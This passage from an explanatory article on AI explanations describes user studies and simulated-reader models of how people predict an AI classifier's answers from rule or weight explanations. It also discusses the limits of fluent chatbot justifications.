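Here α sets how quickly the weight falls as cases become less alike. Suppose someone predicting a loan decision remembers an approval she saw four minutes ago and a refusal she saw one minute ago. Before allowing for time, the approval has a weight of 0.6 and the refusal 0.2, because the approved applicant is more similar to the new one. Allowing for time, the weights are 0.6/2 = 0.3 and 0.2/1 = 0.2, so she expects approval with a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60 per cent. One minute after she saw the approval, its weight would have been 0.6.

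The researchers then collected predictions from 335 people online and worked out which strategy best fitted each person's answers. When people could see which way each detail had pushed the prediction, everyone who didn't appear to be guessing seemed to add up the evidence. When they saw only how important each detail was, 37 to 39 per cent seemed to do so, depending on the data, while 22 to 35 per cent seemed to ignore the explanation. About 14 per cent of all participants seemed to answer at random. People can ignore explanations too, but those who did so here relied on patterns in the cases they had seen, whereas a language model can rely on extensive knowledge of the subject.

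In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim extended this approach to explanations of a whole system. They identified seven strategies from 24 students, then tested 340 people online. Participants learned how an AI classified wines or mushrooms from a list of weights, from a decision tree (a chart of yes/no rules) or from both. These were some of the results when they predicted its answers:

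| | Rules on screen | Rules from memory | Weights on screen | Weights from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | – | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | – |

Rules worked better for mushrooms, whose classification depended on combinations of details, but people had trouble remembering the rules. With weights, accuracy did not differ significantly between trials with and without the explanation. People found it harder to flip the AI's answer by changing one detail. For wine, they succeeded 44 per cent of the time with weights and 27 per cent with rules.

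The simulated reader in this study also chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

Value of a strategy = chance of being right − (cost per second × seconds needed)

For wine, it estimated that following the rules took 9.1 seconds and weighing up the details took 11.1. If the chances of being right were 70 and 73 per cent, and each second reduced a strategy's value by 0.02, the values would be 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52 and 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51, so a reader would follow the rules despite their slightly lower accuracy. When the task was to flip the AI's answer using rules, the model attributed about 43 per cent of attempts to an even quicker strategy, repeating a change from an earlier case.

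This model's average accuracy in predicting the AI was typically within about two points of people's, and within about five or six points in the flipping task. Some of this closeness is to be expected, because the researchers had already fitted the model to the same people's answers. The model in *CoAX* assigned higher probabilities to people's individual answers than ordinary machine-learning models did. But two simpler models did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters, for people who saw which way each detail pushed.

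Before they began, both studies also excluded people who failed a basic test of whether they understood the explanations. *CoAX* excluded 165 people, and *Rules or Weights?* excluded 300, nearly half of those who took its test. A simulated reader based on the remaining participants will probably understand explanations better than the general public does.

These models have an advantage over language models as simulated readers, because they can show whether an explanation fails because people forget a rule, skip a calculation or misread a score. But they cover only short lists of details explained by numbers or rules, and can't yet process a chatbot's written justification. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses before a study with people, not to replace the study.

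### What a fluent explanation adds

A fluent explanation, like a concept-based one, gives a layperson a possible rule, so she doesn't have to find one in the cases herself. This is useful if the model follows the rule and she can tell whether it applies to a new case.

A fluent explanation can still state a false rule, and it may not show which reason matters most or what would happen if one of them changed. A refused loan applicant can understand "Your income is low and you have just changed jobs" and still be unable to predict what a pay rise would do. The people who expected GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find had understood its explanation. They were wrong because the model did not apply its stated reason to the next question, not because they had overfitted to a coincidence or relied on their own opinion.

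In the only direct comparison with people, accuracy rose by two points and confidence rose much more. The study involved 28 students and an old model, so explanations from current models may help more.

Someone using a chatbot can often check an explanation by asking a changed version of the question. A person who reads that pork is hard to find in Casablanca can ask about pork belly, and a loan applicant could ask what the decision would be if she earned $5,000 more. The answer is more informative if she submits a new application with the higher income, because the system then has to decide the case instead of describing what it would do. Most lenders do not let applicants do this, so those applicants must rely on the explanation alone.
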